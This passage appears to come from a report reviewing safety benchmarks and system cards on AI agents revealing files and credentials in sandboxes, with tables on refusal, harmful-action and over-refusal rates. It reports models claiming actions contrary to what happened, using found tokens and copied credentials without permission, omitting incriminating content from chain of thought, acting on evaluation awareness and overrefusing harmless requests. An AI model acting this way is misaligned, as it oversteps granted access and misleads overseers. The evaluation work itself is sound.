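| Reframing | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Follow-up question | 0.6% | 18.5% | 37.1% | 26.7% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 14.7% |
| Incorrect code | 8.5% | 18.7% | 6.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 9.2% | 37.9% |
| Fulfilled | 70.2% | 43.7% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 19.8% | 20.3% | 16.4% |
| Timeout | 12.2% | 17.0% | 14.8% | 20.9% | 65.1% | 53.0% | 28.3% |

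The models rarely refused. o4-mini refused most often and also fulfilled the most requests. Chua calls this paradoxical, but o4-mini could do both because it hardly ever asked a follow-up question, while GPT-4.1 Mini did so more than a third of the time.

Chua interprets the results as evidence of serious vulnerabilities, especially to prompts with an innocent explanation. The evidence for this is mixed. Gemini 2.0 Flash fulfilled fewer of the indirect requests than the direct ones (16.0% against 25.0%), but it also timed out on many more of them (29.3% against 6.7%). Google's documented 30-second limit partly explains the timeouts, and Chua found no equivalent figure for OpenAI.

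It is also unclear whether fulfilling these requests was wrong. Chua kept the prompts within the limits of a typical sandbox, such as 1–2 GB of memory, and programmers sometimes need to run heavy jobs. If the sandbox enforces its limits, the worst result is usually that the program stops. A refusal rate of 0.5% might therefore be sensible, but CIRCLE can't show whether it is because it has no comparison group of plainly harmless tasks.

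CIRCLE tests requests that exhaust the sandbox's resources. It bears on disclosure only indirectly because none of its categories concerns revealing files or credentials. Its method would still work well for testing disclosure. Chua ran the code instead of judging the text alone, and reframing and follow-up questions have close equivalents when users request files. For example, the assistant could offer the user's own uploads instead of the whole disk. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are old.

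### LITMUS: checking the computer as well as the reply

*LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested agents on a real Ubuntu system. It mainly used OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own servers, with six different models. The 819 test cases consist of 117 harmful instructions and six modified versions of each. Of the original 117, 56 involve disclosing information, 42 moving data out, and 20 getting at credentials, with some overlap. *LITMUS* is therefore more relevant to disclosure than *CIRCLE*, though it also covers other actions, such as changing system settings.

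Before and after each case, an automated component restores the computer to a known state. Without this step, a file left over from one case could count as a success in the next. A simulated user gives the instruction, and another component inspects the computer once the conversation ends. One judge then decides from the reply whether the agent reported doing the task, and a separate judge decides from the state of the computer whether it happened. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the original instructions:

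| | The harmful action happened | It didn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reported doing it | 37.5% | 4.9% |
| The agent refused or didn't confirm it | 3.2% | 54.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 carried out about 40.6% of the instructions, the lowest rate of the six models. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest, 71.5%. In 2.9% to 4.8% of cases, depending on the model, the model carried out the action but its reply indicated that it hadn't. All six models followed instructions to send information externally more often than any other kind, at rates of 70% to 97%, but this group has only ten cases.

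The rates of mismatch between words and actions are less certain than the rates of harmful action. When people checked 351 cases, they disagreed with the judge of the computer's state in 2.0% of them and with the judge of the reply in 4.0%. A mistake by either judge can create a mismatch, and the two error rates add up to about 6%, so the true mismatch rate could be well below the reported total of 8% to 10%, although the problem is real. Zhang and colleagues argue that 2.0% is too small to explain the reported mismatches, but that figure leaves out errors in judging the reply.

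The harness had a large effect on scores. When the researchers repeated the test with a different harness, Hermes Agent, GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 58.1% to 34.5%, while Qwen3.6-Plus rose from 55.8% to 76.1%. A company therefore can't assume that a model will score the same in its own product as it did in someone else's.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a simple defence, in which the agent must state an action's effect, and whether it is harmful, before acting. This cut Sonnet 4.6's rate to 10.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2's to 18.2%. These are big improvements, but every case in LITMUS is harmful by design, so an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. The result doesn't show whether the defence would also make an agent refuse harmless requests, such as listing Python packages. Some of the "harmful" cases are also debatable. An instruction to turn off remote login could easily come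 from the server's owner, and the simulated user confirms it if the agent asks whether they are sure.

### System cards and OpenAI's public prompts

AI companies usually publish a system card with a major model, describing the safety tests they ran on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model a score of 99.99% on tests in which a user tries to override instructions from the developer or OpenAI. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on about 0.05% of such attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. For attacks in third-party content, such as a web page, the defence's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

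These scores come from attacks by GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so an outside test is more informative. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 of its own attacks and allowed up to 15 attempts. It estimated that at least one attempt would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it also shows that a nearly perfect score depends heavily on who attacks and how often.

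The 99.99% figure doesn't separately measure how often Astra kept a system prompt private. It is also weak evidence about ordinary requests to look around a sandbox, because a user who asks for a list of files usually isn't trying to override anyone.

OpenAI's tests of agents in simulated workplaces come closer. Astra's rate of data exfiltration in these tests was 4.3%, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving the models a written policy on when to ask for confirmation lowered Sol's rate to 8.8% but left Astra's almost unchanged at 4.5%. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks confusing, so the rates in normal use are probably much lower.

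The most relevant evidence in the card is one example from a test in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with the new model and looked for misbehaviour. The user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra looked through the running service's settings, found a secret token, and used it to read Slack messages as the service. The user hadn't given it permission to extract a credential. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Sol searched hidden folders for saved credentials and copied them to another machine to restart a failed job.

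Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall for serious misbehaviour in these replayed tasks (34 compared with 73), but more for searching for credentials. A test containing only requests to reveal secrets would miss this problem, because in both examples the user wanted something harmless and the model went further than it needed to.

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) also describes tests of how honestly a model reports what it finds in its environment. The tests gave an early version of Codex tasks in which, for example, the container lacked files that the user had mentioned. The share of cases in which the model correctly said that it couldn't complete the task rose from 15% before training aimed at this problem to 85% afterwards.

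OpenAI has published its test prompts for the Model Spec as a whole. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 specific points in the Spec. In one, a developer tells the model to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, and the user asks for three. A reply with more than one haiku fails. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Spec, the conversation and a short note on what counts as compliance, then gives a score from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and a median of 6 or 7 is a pass.

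GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't weight the prompts by importance or by how often the situations occur. The prompts cover only text conversations, mostly simple everyday ones, and OpenAI tests agents internally. Such a prompt could show whether a model describes its Python tool honestly, but not whether it opens a file it should have left alone.

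Outside audits face similar limits. *SpecEval* used 2,360 prompts to check 16 models against their developers' published rules, and found significant discrepancies even when a developer's own model did the grading. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that system cards report a test for every behaviour in a company's specification, or explain why there isn't one. This would at least show which parts of the rules nobody has tested on a model with a sandbox.

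### Tests involving an agent's own files

No public test from 2026 appears to measure how assistants respond to ordinary requests to list or export files in their own execution environment. In the closest work, *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) and *SEEK* (2026) examine whether users can extract an agent's skill files, and *When GPT Spills the Tea* (2025) does the same for the reference files in custom GPTs.

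All three treat disclosure as the harm. This is reasonable if a business sells the skill, but it doesn't fit a product like Muse, whose users may export the files. *When GPT Spills the Tea* also notes that people commonly see it as evidence of a leak when a GPT lists file names. If a test applied that standard to every sandbox, an assistant would fail for telling a user that their spreadsheet had uploaded.

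Its more detailed scale would be more useful because it distinguishes a file's number, type, size, title and content from the original file. A tester could use it to distinguish an assistant that mentions a developer's file from one that hands over a copy.

### Two error rates

Two rates measure the opposite mistakes an assistant can make when asked about its environment. The harmful disclosure rate is the share of harmful requests in which it reveals something it shouldn't. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it declines. Neither rate can be calculated from the other because they cover different requests. A model could get a disclosure rate of zero by refusing every request, or an over-refusal rate of zero by refusing none.

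Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, measured both kinds of mistake for 13 models in simulated office and software tasks that lasted 14.7 turns on average. Here are four of them:

| Model | Unsafe completion | Over-refusal | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 7% | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 10% | 95.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 17% | 83.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 30% | 63.8 |

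Claude Opus 4.6 did fewer unsafe things than Llama-3.3-70B but scored much lower overall because it was less useful on permitted tasks. The overall score alone doesn't show this tradeoff. A hospital might still prefer Claude Opus 4.6 for its safety, though a company that makes a coding tool probably wouldn't.

Haiku did badly on both measures, so caution and helpfulness don't simply trade off. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they tested agents on phishing sites, which are fake websites that try to collect passwords. They matched each fake site with a genuine one and counted what the agents submitted. Most defences that reduced leaks also stopped agents from using genuine sites. But when the user had asked the agent to log in, giving it a list of trusted addresses and telling it to check the list reduced both errors for most models. A list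 of the user's folders might help in a similar way in a sandbox, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Even two low error rates can lead to a bad result if harmful requests are rare. In an invented example, users make a million requests to inspect a sandbox, 1,000 of them are harmful, and every harmful request the model doesn't refuse causes a leak.

| | 999,000 harmless requests | 1,000 harmful requests |
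|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | Refuses 2%: 19,980 wrong refusals | Refuses 95%: 950 leaks prevented |
| Permissive model | Refuses 0.1%: 999 wrong refusals | Refuses 80%: 800 leaks prevented |

Even at a 2% over-refusal rate, the cautious model wrongly refuses about 21 people for every leak it prevents. Compared with the permissive model, it prevents 150 more leaks but makes 18,981 more wrong refusals, or about 127 for each extra leak prevented.

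More generally, let p be the share of requests that are harmful, f the over-refusal rate, and r the rate at which the model refuses harmful requests. Wrong refusals outnumber prevented leaks whenever p < f / (f + r). For the cautious model, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.97, so the two are equal when about 2.1% of requests are harmful.

Which model is better also depends on what the leaks would expose. Annoying 127 users to prevent one leak may be justified if it would expose patients' records, but 127 is far too many if it would expose the name of a test server. To choose, a company needs both error rates, an estimate of how common harmful requests are, and a view of how bad each mistake is. Companies don't appear to publish what share of requests to inspect the environment are harmful.

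Measuring a low over-refusal rate also takes many prompts. If a model refuses none of 300 harmless requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). In the example above, a 1% rate would mean nearly 10,000 wrong refusals.

### What can spoil a test

A grader that reads only the final message will accept an invented account as fact. Checking the files, the command log and the network traffic is more reliable. A grader that also reads the model's chain of thought can still lose evidence if the model leaves incriminating information out of it. OpenAI judged the chain of thought to identify misbehaviour in its replayed coding tasks, and reports in the same system card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 may therefore be due to the grader having less evidence.

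A grader can also mistake incompetence for caution. If an agent looks for the password in the wrong folder and gives up, nothing leaks, but a more capable model might find it. Asif and colleagues use a separate category, "indeterminate", for cases where a tool or the environment fails. A tester can also check beforehand that the model can open an equally well-hidden file when it has permission.

Planted secrets that look fake can make test results misleading. Testers can't use real passwords, so they make some up. If a file called secrets.txt contains "test-password-123", a model may correctly treat the value as a placeholder and print it, and the tester would record a leak even though the value was worthless. Another model may refuse because the trap is obvious, but later print a realistic key that it finds in an ordinary log file.

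A better planted secret has the right length and format, sits where a developer might leave one, and is different in every run. It can also be a working credential, as long as it opens only a dummy service that records each use. The tester would then catch cases like Astra's Slack token, in which the model used a credential without necessarily showing it to anyone. Ahmed and colleagues do part of this by checking what agents submit against the made-up details they were given.

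A model that suspects it is being tested might be more careful than usual, or less. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The UK's AI Security Institute saw Astra attack simulated targets outside its assigned scope and couldn't tell how much the model's suspicion that it was in a simulation had contributed.

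Replaying real tasks reduces the problem. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But excluding those tasks only removes cases where a model wrote down its suspicion. The tasks also came from OpenAI's staff, who probably ask for different things than a shop's customers do.

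**Answers that depend on policy.** Before asking a model for its whole root filesystem, a tester has to decide whether handing it over counts as a pass. It does for Muse but not for a shop's assistant. Asif and colleagues give every scenario its own policy and judge each action against it, so the same action can be right in one scenario and wrong in another. A test for sandboxes could likewise send the same request under a system prompt that permits exports, one that forbids them and one that doesn't mention files. A model that gives the same answer under the first two prompts isn't following the policy.

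The third version has no agreed answer in many cases, so marking it right or wrong would mostly measure the tester's own opinion. The tester can still repeat the request, say, 50 times and count how often the answer changes. If a model exports the files for half of its users and calls the same request a security risk for the rest, one half got the wrong answer whatever the policy is.
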